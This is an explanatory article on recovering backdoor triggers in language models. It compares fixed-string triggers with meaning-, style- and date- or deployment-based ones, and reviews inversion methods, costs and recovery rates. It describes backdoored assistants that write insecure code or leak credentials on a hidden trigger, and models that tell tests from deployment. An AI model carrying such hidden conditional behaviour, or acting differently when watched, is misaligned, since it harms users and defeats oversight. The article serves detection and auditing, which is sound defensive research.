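# How hard it is to recover backdoor triggers based on meaning, style or context, compared with fixed strings

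## What is a backdoor trigger, and what counts as recovering one?

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model show a particular behaviour, the *target behaviour*, only when its input meets a hidden condition, the *trigger*. On all other inputs the model works normally. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to plant a backdoor. An attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the training examples, replaces their correct answers with the ones the attacker wants, and trains the model on the altered and unaltered examples together. Training lowers the error on both, so the model still scores well on ordinary test data and users have no reason to suspect it.

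A hypothetical coding assistant writes sound code for nearly everyone, but writes code with a security hole when its trigger is present. Four versions of it differ only in the trigger. The four triggers are the letters "cf" in the prompt, a mention of fruit in the prompt, a request written in verse, and the year appearing to be 2027 or later.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write such a rule as a conditional policy. For an input $x$, an output $y$ and a trigger $T$,

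$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p_b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p_t$ the target behaviour. The condition $T \in x$ fits the "cf" model exactly, since a prompt either contains those letters or does not. It fits the verse model badly, because no particular piece of a poem is the verse. A more general form replaces $T \in x$ with a yes-or-no function $C(x)$. For the "cf" model, one line of code can compute $C$. For the fruit model $C$ is a judgement about meaning, and nobody can list all the inputs for which it holds.

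### A ladder of triggers

Triggers can sit at various distances from a fixed string. The coding assistant could have any of these:

| Rung | The assistant writes flawed code when | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | the prompt contains "cf" | token |
| Synonyms of a word | the prompt contains "quickly", "fast" or any other word for speed | semantic |
| Topic or entity | the prompt mentions fruit | semantic |
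| Conjunction of topics | the prompt mentions both fruit and the sea | semantic |
| Grammatical pattern | the request opens with a "when" or "if" clause | stylistic |
| Writing style | the request is in verse | stylistic |
| Date | the year appears to be 2027 or later | contextual |
| Sign of deployment | the prompt looks like a real customer's work and not a test | contextual |

A *token trigger* is named after tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model splits its input into. The term *conceptual trigger* covers semantic, stylistic and contextual triggers, which no single string defines.

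Researchers have planted backdoors with most of these types of trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses two token triggers, the made-up word "BadMagic" and a random string of 27 letters, inserted anywhere in the instruction. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. This is also a token trigger, even though the word has a meaning in English, because the model responds to a sequence of five tokens. Deploying the model doesn't activate the backdoor unless someone types them.

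The synonym rung can appear without anyone intending it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, trained models to summarise documents and poisoned 2% of the examples that asked for a short summary. In those examples the request began with "Briefly" instead of "Tersely", and the answer was a long summary. Other words for "briefly", such as "succinctly" and "compactly", then also brought overlong summaries, although the attack had planted only one word. (Clean models wrote longer summaries for these synonyms too, but by a smaller margin.)

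In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built models with triggers ranging from a rare string to the subject of the prompt. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes conjunction triggers, which fire only if a query contains every keyword in a set of up to five ordinary trade terms, in any position. One backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) combines topic and style, requiring both Harry Potter as the subject and an obsessive manner of writing about it.

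*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates grammar and style triggers with sentences before and after an attacker's rewriting. In a grammar example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The meaning is the same, and the trigger is the clause structure. In a style example, a complaint about paying a thousand dollars to learn of a dog's kidney failure becomes "And charge me for my dog, which, sickly, dies of kidney troubles". Zeng and colleagues point out that sentences rewritten in these ways need not share any words. They call such triggers dynamic, and fixed words or phrases static.

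Contextual triggers are in the information around the request. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained software agents that behave normally until the system date reaches a chosen year, then also upload the user's credentials to an outside address. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the user's city or network address, recorded in the agent's standing instructions, as triggers, along with the language or formality of the request.

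The order of the rungs is rough. The date trigger in *SilentCall* is an abstract idea, but in the experiment it was a single year in the system message, so a searcher who tried that year there would set it off. Covering a topic, by contrast, may take thousands of different strings. The word "syntactic" usually refers to grammar, as it does for Zeng and colleagues, but *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for triggers made of particular tokens and contrasts it with "semantic".

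### Recovery, elicitation and detection

An auditor looking for a trigger may only be able to send prompts and read answers, or may have the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. With the weights, an auditor can compute the *gradient*, which measures how much a small change in each of those numbers would raise the probability of a chosen output. Many methods of *trigger search*, also called trigger inversion, use the gradient to choose which token to try next. These methods require a chosen output and always return a string.

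Such a search can aim at several things:

- *Recovery* means stating the true condition, $C$.
- *Elicitation* means finding any input that produces the target behaviour.
- *Detection* means judging only whether the model has a backdoor at all.

For the "cf" model, a search that returns "cf" has done all of these. For the fruit model, a search might return "mango". That input meets the planted condition and brings out the flawed code, so elicitation has succeeded. But an auditor who concludes that the trigger is the word "mango" has the condition wrong, and a filter for that word would let "plum" through. The search might also return gibberish that has nothing to do with fruit but still brings out flawed code. This is a *substitute trigger*, an input that produces the target behaviour without meeting the planted condition, and an auditor learns even less from it about that condition. Substitutes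 are common. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in each attack it examined, words other than the planted trigger also brought out harmful answers.

The clearest measurement of the gap between eliciting a backdoor's behaviour and recovering its trigger comes from a 2023 competition, analysed in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024). The organisers planted 1,000 string triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Contestants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Submissions were scored on reverse-engineered attack success rate, which measured how closely the model's output under the submitted triggers matched the target, and on recall, which measured how closely the submitted triggers overlapped in wording with the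 planted ones. The winning team scored 0.987 on attack success and 0.167 on recall. Random sentences resembling the example triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall through accidental overlaps, so the team elicited the targets almost perfectly but recovered practically none of the planted triggers. This happened even though the targets were known and the triggers were fixed strings, the easiest kind to recover. Part of the reason is that the planted triggers were often not the best inputs for producing their targets, and the optimiser could easily find better ones nearby.

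This kind of recall score does not work for conceptual triggers because it compares strings, and a trigger such as "mentions fruit" has no reference string. Somebody has to judge whether a proposed description matches the planted condition, and sometimes the true condition is unclear. Li and colleagues' search returned the planted word "Briefly" in 14 to 19 of 20 runs, depending on the model. That is a success by the attacker's records, but the rule the model had learned also covered "succinctly", so "Briefly" alone does not describe it.

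A prompt that elicits the backdoor behaviour can also make a clean model look backdoored. Any coding assistant will write flawed code if prompted to. Li and colleagues had this problem when they searched only for words that lengthen summaries. The search ranked "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed" near the top, which are open requests for length. It flagged every poisoned model, but it also flagged between 7 and 10 of every 10 clean ones, and it never found "Briefly". The researchers then penalised candidates that push the model's internal state in the same direction as an open request for a long summary. With this penalty, the search flagged 0 to 3 of every 10 clean models and still caught at least 8 of every 10 poisoned ones.

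An auditor might recover part of a trigger without ever eliciting the behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a statistic that picks one token of a trigger phrase out of the whole vocabulary using only the weights, without running the model. An attacker who knows the statistic can train against it, which reduced recovery to 0 of 2 models at every strength tested while the backdoor kept working. Detection can also succeed without recovery or elicitation. *CLIBE* detects backdoors by perturbing a model's weights and examining the result, without producing a trigger. For the 2027 model, detection may be the most an auditor can achieve if every test prompt carries a 2026 date.

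Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that scanning a model for backdoors often doesn't require recovering the full trigger, because it is easier to elicit the behaviour. They took random subsets of the tokens in the DEPLOYMENT string and found that fragments frequently set off the behaviour. In one small model, a single token did so about half the time. A partial reconstruction is then enough to expose a compromised model. This is useful to someone deciding whether to install a model, but less useful for working out who would have received the flawed code and when, which requires knowing the trigger condition.

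### The basic measures

The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs with a given trigger that produce the target behaviour. It is specific to both the trigger and the model. For example, the fruit model might have a rate of 98% for prompts about fruit and 40% for some gibberish string. Cheng and colleagues use it alongside accuracy on clean inputs, which should stay high if the backdoor is well hidden.

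A detector's *true positive rate* is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of clean models it flags. Pallakonda and colleagues instead use "false positive rate" for the share of ordinary conversations in which the backdoored agent misbehaves without its trigger, which describes the backdoor rather than a detector.

False positives are a serious problem when backdoors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 models have backdoors, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20% would flag 9 backdoored models and 198 clean ones, so about one alarm in 23 would be real. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes false positives as a major issue throughout that US intelligence research programme. Models also learn accidental shortcuts from their training data that act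 much like planted triggers, and the programme came to call these "natural" trojans.

### The currencies of cost

"Harder to recover" can mean several kinds of expense, and a method may save on one by spending another.

The most direct measure of difficulty is the number of *model passes*, or how many times the searcher has to run the model on a candidate. Reading a token from the weights takes no passes. Trying every English token in the vocabulary as a one-token trigger means testing about 41,000 candidates on the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues used. One such scan of the 8-billion-parameter model took 12 to 17 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Finding a three-token phrase takes about 51 scans, or 10 to 14 hours. Including scans of the deliberately poisoned practice models that the researchers used to tune the method, the total is about 261 scans, or two to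 three days.

Some methods sample from the model and look for traces of the trigger, so their effort is measured by the number of samples. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw 510 per model to look for poisoned training data that the model has memorised. The same approach did poorly on the Harry Potter backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger. That sample was a plain question about a book title, which would not have set off the behaviour because it lacked the obsessive manner.

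Methods for recovering triggers differ in how much prior knowledge they need, which is easy to overlook. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that trigger inversion has to know the attacker's target or enumerate the possible ones. The competition gave entrants the exact target strings. Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker's target was longer output, and they had 150 clean examples each of short and long summaries. To find the coding assistant's trigger, a searcher would have to suspect flawed code in particular and score it automatically, which is harder than checking for a fixed sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method needs only the model's files, while other methods need the original model from which the suspect model was made.

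Recovering a trigger based on meaning, style or context takes human interpretation, which is barely needed for fixed strings. Petrowitsch and colleagues' methods return ranked lists of tokens, which an auditor has to read, group by meaning or pass to another model. If such a list for the fruit model held "mango", "orchard" and "ripe", someone would have to identify fruit as the common theme, then test whether vegetables also activate the backdoor.

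The last measure of difficulty is the failure rate at a fixed compute budget. If a search never finds the trigger, we know only the minimum compute that success would take. The competition capped each method at two A100 GPU-days. Without a common cap, comparing a string trigger with a topic trigger is not very informative. A failed search for the topic might have needed ten times the compute, or it might never have worked.

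### Why situations matter more than odd strings

The first coding assistant misbehaves only if someone types "cf", by design or by accident. A trigger based on the year 2027 activates for every user at once when that year begins, without anyone having to type a special string. A trigger based on signs of deployment is worse for an auditor, because it stays inactive during the tests that are supposed to find it.

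Rules of this sort are easy enough to teach. *PoisonBench* (2024) trained models to change behaviour according to a stated year, with the boundary in mid-2023. The models also changed behaviour for later years absent from the training data, including 2027, but behaved like clean models for 2020 and 2021, so they had learned something closer to "after the boundary" than a list of years.

Current models also carry the information that such a trigger would need. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier on the internal activations could tell test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined. Its score (AUROC) was above 0.7, a moderate signal on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) finds that remarks about being in an alignment test are much more common in such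 tests than in production, and that small mismatches between the two settings can be enough to reveal a test. Nobody planted a rule in these models, so this is not a backdoor, but it raises the same worry. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) states that worry in general form: a model that can tell it is under evaluation may act differently there, and the measurement then no longer describes its behaviour in use. Better tests may not fully solve this. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, observes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real life, so the task itself can reveal the test.

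Large-scale testing has mostly used the simplest triggers. The TrojAI programme built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, across images, text and other domains. Its text rounds used only single words or short phrases as triggers. They did not test triggers made of abstract concepts or conversational context, which Reese and colleagues warn make traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language models.

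## What does it cost to find a trigger that is a fixed string?

A searcher who suspects a fixed string starts with a set of ordinary prompts, adds the same candidate string to all of them, and measures how close the model comes to the target behaviour. For prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a candidate string $s$ and a chosen output $y$, the search looks for the $s$ that minimises the average loss

$$L(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y \mid x_i \oplus s)$$

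where $x_i \oplus s$ is the prompt with the string added, usually at the end. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the chosen output a probability of 0.9, and about 6.9 if the probability is 0.001. The search averages over many prompts because a trigger has to work whatever the user asks.

*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applies this objective to text classifiers, such as a model that labels film reviews positive or negative. The searcher doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the search runs once for each label. The detector flags a model if the lowest loss across these searches falls below a threshold. This assumes that a backdoored model is much easier to flip to the attacker's label than to any other, and much easier to flip than a clean model.

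An open-ended model has no short list of labels, so the searcher has to pick $y$. If $y$ is the opening of one unsafe function call, the search could miss a backdoor that makes a coding assistant write a different kind of flaw.

### The size of the search space

A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 possible one-token triggers and $32{,}000^5$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$, possible five-token triggers. Testing each token on 20 prompts takes 640,000 passes through the model, and testing every pair takes about 20 billion. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model described above, covering all pairs would take 41,000 scans of at least 12 minutes each, or about eleven months on the same processor.

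Many current models have larger vocabularies. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports sizes of up to 150,000 tokens, which allow more than 3 quadrillion three-token strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues call a search over the whole vocabulary infeasible for many modern models, and first narrow the search with memorised training data. The methods below work without such data, and each chooses the few strings to test in a different way.

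### Swapping tokens with the help of the gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) was designed in 2023 to find *jailbreaks*, inputs that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, set out the algorithm and its settings for recovering unknown inputs:

1. Start with any string of the chosen length.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient of the loss. This gives an estimate, for each position in the string, of how much the loss would change if any other token stood there.
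3. Shortlist the most promising tokens for each position (128 in their experiments).
4. Make several hundred copies of the string, and in each copy swap one token, at a random position, for a random token from that position's shortlist.
5. Run the model on all the copies, keep the one with the lowest loss, and return to step 2.

The last step is needed because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes to an embedding, and replacing one token with another is a large change. The gradient is therefore accurate enough to shortlist candidate tokens but not to pick the best one.

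To reconstruct a single input, Skapars and colleagues ran 700 rounds with 700 copies each, a total of 490,700 forward passes including one per round for the gradient. A trigger search that averages over 20 prompts would need about 9.8 million passes at the same settings. That is 15 times as many as testing every one-token trigger, but the search can look for strings of any length.

### Searching over mixtures of words

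Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, and a choice between words doesn't. Shen and colleagues' method, DBS (dynamic bound-scaling), gets around this by replacing each token of the trigger with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, which has 30,522 tokens in BERT, an older language model. If $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$, the model receives

$$e = \sum_j \alpha_j e_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

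The weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and add up to 1, and the search adjusts all the $w_j$ at once. A mixture with all its weight on one token is that token.

The temperature $\lambda$ controls how evenly the weight is spread across tokens. At a high temperature the loss changes smoothly, but the search tends to settle on mixtures that produce the target behaviour without corresponding to any word. Nobody trained the model on such inputs, so its behaviour on them is largely undefined. At a low temperature the mixture is close to a single token, but the search easily gets stuck on tokens that don't work.

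DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it only once the loss is small. If the loss rises and stays high at the new temperature, the method randomises its position or goes back to a higher temperature. Shen and colleagues argue that the planted trigger must have a very small loss at every temperature, so any result with a large loss is only a local optimum. In most optimisation problems, there is no way to tell a local optimum from the global one.

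Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 1,584 models from the TrojAI programme and 120 models with stealthier attacks. It detected backdoors more accurately than four other methods, and its largest margin over each one ranged from 12 to 43 percentage points. Training the models to ignore the strings that DBS found cut the attack success rate from 0.987 to 0.058. But these results are for detecting and removing backdoors, and *CSO-LLM* points out that Shen and colleagues never showed that the strings were the planted triggers.

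A case in Xie, He and colleagues (2025), *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, suggests that the planted trigger often may not be the string with the lowest loss. In one TrojAI model the attacker planted the word "tale", but "marven" was more likely to produce the attacker's label. "Tale" had a low loss, as Shen and colleagues expect, but "marven" had a lower one, so a perfect search would return "marven". Xie and colleagues steered their search towards "tale" by adding a penalty for strings that disrupt the surrounding text, which helps only if the attacker chose a trigger that fits in.

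PICCOLO, a 2022 method from largely the same team as DBS, optimises over whole words instead of tokens. Xie and colleagues explain that it rewrites the model's input step in an equivalent form that gradients can pass through. Searching over words matters because a token search can return fragments from around the real trigger, as they observed with DBS. In their comparison, PICCOLO's strings matched the planted triggers better than DBS's did, but they describe every method's accuracy, including their own, as limited. PICCOLO reached similar losses on clean and backdoored models, so the loss was a poor guide to whether a model had a backdoor. PICCOLO decides that by separately analysing the words it finds.

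Xie and colleagues give a formula for the cost of their own mixture search:

$$\text{time} \propto \text{epochs} \times \text{samples} \times \text{model size}$$

An epoch here is one round of adjustment over all the sample prompts. With 200 epochs and 20 samples, the search takes 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes for each possible target label, or 28,000 forward and 28,000 backward for a classifier with seven labels. The single-token scan took 640,000 passes. The main appeal of this kind of search is that its formula doesn't include vocabulary size or trigger length, though it does include model size. The TrojAI models used for timing averaged 48 to 87 million parameters, so the same search on an 8-billion-parameter model should take roughly 90 to 170 times as much computation. The formula also covers only one run, whether or not that run finds a trigger.

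### Growing a string from good single tokens

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, test only real tokens, not mixtures. Their greedy search scores every token and keeps the best 20. It then combines each of these with every token in the vocabulary, in different orders, and keeps the best 20 pairs. A third round produces three-token strings.

As in the search for overlong summaries, words that are not the trigger can score well, such as "magnificent" when the target label is "positive". The method first drops about 6,000 tokens that the original model strongly associates with one of the labels. It then penalises any candidate whose internal activations resemble those of real examples of the target label.

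The phrase "Tell me seriously" was planted in five copies of Flan-T5-small, a small Google model, so that it would turn negative reviews positive. The token "seriously" ranked between second and fifth among single tokens in all five. In the model with the fewest poisoned examples, "Tell seriously" ranked eighth among pairs, and the full phrase ranked second among triples, behind "Overall some treat". If the search had kept only five candidates per round, it would have discarded the pair and probably never reached the phrase.

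*CSO-LLM* gives a formula for the cost of this kind of search. If one scan of the vocabulary takes time $\mathcal{T}$, the search keeps $N$ candidates, there are $K$ possible labels and the longest string has $J$ tokens, the total is about

$$K \left( \mathcal{T} + N \mathcal{T} \sum_{j=2}^{J} j \right)$$

With 20 candidates, reaching three tokens takes $1 + 20 \times (2 + 3) = 101$ scans per label. In the 32,000-token example this is about 65 million passes. Reaching five tokens takes 281 scans, or about 180 million passes. The cost therefore grows roughly with the square of the trigger's length, where an exhaustive search multiplies it by 32,000 for each extra token. (The 51 scans quoted earlier for a three-token phrase fit the same formula with ten candidates.)

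This saving depends on parts of the trigger having some effect by themselves. If "seriously" did nothing without "Tell me", it would score no better than a random token and the first round would drop it. The SOS attack prevents such partial effects by adding fragments of the trigger phrase to the training data with correct answers, so that only the complete phrase activates the backdoor. Xie and colleagues found SOS harder to detect by trigger inversion than the simpler attacks they tested.

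### How often the methods recover a planted string

*CSO-LLM* has the most direct comparison of these methods on language models. It plants a one-token trigger, "mb", and a three-token trigger, "Tell me seriously", in four models trained as classifiers, with ten poisoned copies for each setting. It limits the greedy search to about 58,000 English tokens and changes the search's penalty so that it applies to candidates that push the model's activations from examples of other labels towards examples of the target label. In one poisoned model, the new penalty moves "seriously" from 830th place among single tokens to second.

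The table shows the percentage of planted trigger tokens that appeared in the recovered string. The task was labelling film reviews, and the attacker had mislabelled the poisoned examples. The results are for the higher of the poisoning rates tested. GBDA is another mixture search, and UAT is an older relative of GCG that chooses tokens by their estimated effect on the loss.

| Method | Tokens in trigger | Flan-T5-small | Flan-T5-large | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
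|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search with penalty | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Greedy search without penalty | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| UAT | 1 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| | 3 | 27 | 27 | 3 | 7 |
| DBS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GBDA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| PICCOLO | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

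PICCOLO has no one-token result because "mb" was not in its word list. The penalised greedy search did slightly worse when the poisoned examples kept their correct labels, but it still recovered at least 22 of 30 tokens of the three-token phrase in every setting. The other methods usually recovered much less of the three-token phrase than of the single token, and the mixture searches recovered almost nothing of either.

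I would not read too much into the exact figures for the weaker methods.

These results come from the team whose method performed best. The results for greedy search without the penalty are also identical in three different settings, including the Qwen3-4B column here, so some may be copying errors. The gap between the methods is far too large for this to explain.

The greedy search, the successful method, is also by far the slowest. On Qwen3-0.6B with two labels, it took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) per model on one A100, compared with 8 minutes for DBS, 20 for GBDA, 60 for PICCOLO and 75 for UAT. By the formula above, it would take more than three days with seven labels. Recovering even a short fixed string therefore took about 175 times as long as running DBS, which mostly failed.

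Detecting a backdoor was sometimes much easier than recovering its trigger. On the same small model and task, PICCOLO flagged 39 of 40 models with the "mb" backdoor and none of the 10 clean ones. It could not have returned "mb", so it must have relied on substitute triggers.

The penalty also makes the search miss some triggers. When "fabulous magnificent" was the trigger for a positive label, the greedy search detected none of the ten models, because the trigger pointed in the direction that the penalty discourages. This backdoor was harder to hide in other ways, though. Other words of praise, such as "excellent", set off the target label too, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the neutral phrase. A filter for out-of-place words also caught both trigger words.

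All these results depend on how the attacker trained the model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensively they trained models on the poisoned data. They found that both lighter and heavier training than the usual benchmark settings made backdoors significantly harder to detect, including for methods based on trigger inversion.

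### What extra information saves

Recovery becomes much easier if the searcher knows the exact probabilities the model gave to each next token when the trigger was present. Skapars and colleagues developed a mixture search, SODA, for this case. They tested it on random inputs and counted only exact matches. On Qwen-2.5-3B, it recovered 100% of one-token inputs, 94% of three-token inputs, 42% of five-token inputs and none of the ten-token inputs. A single search on this model took about 25 minutes with the full 100,000 steps.

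They also ran SODA on a model from the 2023 trojan competition and recovered the exact strings of six planted triggers, each in under 1,000 steps. The competition's winners had found almost none of the planted strings. Very few inputs produce exactly the same probabilities, so substitute strings no longer match.

Without the probabilities, an input that fits the known output is more likely to be the original when that output is longer. In a test on inputs of up to three tokens, SODA had only the text of the output. When that was a single token, 98% of the inputs that it found to fit were not the original one. The share fell to 15% at 25 tokens and zero at 50. Many more inputs can produce a short target such as "positive" than a long fixed sentence. But even with 100 tokens of output, SODA recovered only about 17% of the inputs, because most of its searches found no input that fitted.

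An auditor rarely has these probabilities, because they can only be recorded when someone uses the trigger. The auditor also has to guess the trigger's length. As Skapars and colleagues note, a failed search may mean that no such input exists, that it has a different length, or that the search missed it.

Access to clean models trained in the same way also makes a trigger easier to find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares the suspect model's weights with those of clean versions. On two models of up to about 500 million parameters, the raw comparison ranked a trigger token first in 14 of 15 runs. It failed on two other models, but succeeded in all six runs once the researchers corrected for the normal variation between clean models. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw comparison ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th, and the researchers did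 not run the corrected version at that size.

### Strings that work but were never planted

Most of the tests above used classifiers with a short list of labels. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested less clear-cut behaviour. They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the version, the trigger made the model answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a strongly negative tone, or disparage a particular person. The searcher has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

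In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes and colleagues describe the simplest search, which adds each candidate from a list to a set of prompts and measures the attack success rate. The list combined a curated set of possible triggers with 12,000 random tokens. The planted trigger often scored very highly, but so did many other tokens, because training the backdoor had made the models easier to jailbreak in general.

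The version in *ToxScreen* tests about 24,000 random tokens on 150 prompts, which takes 3.6 million answers per scan. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to stop refusing, 344 candidates beat it. Some of the first places mean little because random tokens often worked too. In one Qwen3-4B model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of the random tokens also produced that label. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to stop refusing, the median random token worked 53% of the time.

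The researchers had also put the planted trigger in the list of candidates. This tests whether a scan can identify the trigger in a list that contains it, which is easier than finding it from scratch. The difference is small for a single common token, because a scan of the whole vocabulary would include it anyway. But a scan of single tokens would never include the full string of a phrase such as "Joe Biden".

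GCG, which had to build its own string, never recovered a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues used it to optimise five tokens to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", with up to 300 rounds of 256 candidates. It found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. They also tried a variant that suppresses the model's *refusal direction*, a direction in its internal activations that tracks whether it is about to refuse. This variant found stronger jailbreaks, but its recovery rate was also 0%.

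Their best method tries to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. It measures how strongly a change in the input affects the link between refusal and the weights responsible for it. This is a second derivative, or curvature, and the researchers write its size as $\sigma_1$. For a candidate $c$ they compute

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}$$

An ordinary jailbreak weakens the refusal signal, which still depends on the same weights. A planted trigger seems to make the computation bypass those weights, so $\rho$ falls. Keeping only candidates with $\rho \leq 0.80$ removed most of the false positives and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

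The LessWrong post reports that a scan combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, against 0% for GCG and its variant. *ToxScreen* doesn't repeat the 42% figure. The comparison also favours the scan because it ranks a prepared list of candidates, while GCG has to construct a string from scratch. The scan also needs more computation per candidate, since estimating $\sigma_1$ takes repeated calculations, each requiring about two backward passes.

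*ToxScreen* concludes that the simple scan recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works well. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 conference abstract that appears to come from the same project, says that none of the techniques reliably found backdoors and that a search is likely to turn up jailbreaks instead. Both can be true, because a scan can rank the planted trigger first and still leave an auditor with a long list of other strings that also work. It was easier to tell that something was wrong with the models than to find the trigger, since some backdoors changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 percentage points.

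Two of the project's triggers go beyond a fixed string. One of them, the "Biden" trigger, is a set of phrases for one person. The training data used variations such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and the researchers then tested "Joe Biden", which was not in that data. In Llama-3.1-8B, phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had learned something like "prominent US politicians". "Joe Biden" would then be only one instance of the condition, as "mango" is for the fruit model.

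The other trigger is a style. The researchers rewrote the poisoned prompts in exaggerated Gen Z slang, with words such as "fam" and "ngl", so no single string appeared in all of them. They report no recovery result for this trigger, but they say in the post that they expect token scans to fail on backdoors whose triggers are not made of one or a few tokens.

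## Why does a search for strings break down when the trigger is not a string?

A token trigger adds the same string $s^*$ to every prompt $x$, giving $x \oplus s^*$. For a conceptual trigger, the attacker needs a rewriting $t$ that gives each prompt the required property, so that $C(t(x))$ is true. If the property is being written in verse, requests for a sorting function and a login page become two poems that may have no words in common.

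*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) has a definition that covers both cases. A backdoor is a pair of functions: $t$ changes the input, and $r$ changes the correct output $y$ into the one the attacker wants. The success rate on a model $F$ is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\left[F(t(x)) = r(y)\right]$$

The models in that paper take program code as input. With a fixed trigger, $t$ inserts the same dead code (code that never runs) into every program. With a "grammatical" trigger, $t$ is randomised, so the inserted code can differ between programs. The output can vary too. For example, a model that describes code could put "This method is thread safe" before its usual description.

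The string searches described above cover only the special case $t(x) = x \oplus s$, with one chosen output. Covering other triggers requires a search over rewritings of the prompt, but Zeng and colleagues point out that a trigger that changes from sample to sample is hard to put into a concise mathematical form. A search that can rewrite each prompt freely can also change what the prompt means. For example, replacing "dull" with "superb" in a film review changes the correct label from negative to positive, so the model should change its answer. Requiring one string to work on every prompt excludes most changes of this kind, because few strings reverse the meaning of every text they are added to. A search over rewritings needs some other way to tell a trigger from an edit that changes the correct label.

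### How well can a single string do?

Let $A(s)$ be the share of prompts on which adding the string $s$ produces the target behaviour. The ceiling for any string search is $\max_s A(s)$. For a token trigger, the ceiling is at least the attack success rate of the planted string, which is usually close to 100%.

How well a string search can work against a conceptual trigger depends on whether one string can give the triggering property to any prompt. Adding "mango" makes any prompt mention fruit, so the search can work well on the model triggered by fruit. It is much more limited when the trigger is verse, because adding five tokens to a prose request does not turn it into verse.

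Grammar triggers lie somewhere between these cases, and Zeng and colleagues measured how far fixed phrases get with one of them. The attack, Hidden Killer, is the one that makes sentences open with a "when" or "if" clause. PICCOLO's developers had reported that their search could recover typical openings such as "when you" and "if you". Zeng and colleagues took the 12 most frequent openings in the poisoned film reviews and tested each one on ordinary reviews, using ten backdoored BERT models. These are five of the 12:

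| Phrase | Share of poisoned sentences | Attack success rate of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| When you | 32% | 41% |
| If you | 21% | 37% |
| When they | 7% | 41% |
| When he | 3% | 38% |
| When the | 1% | 20% |

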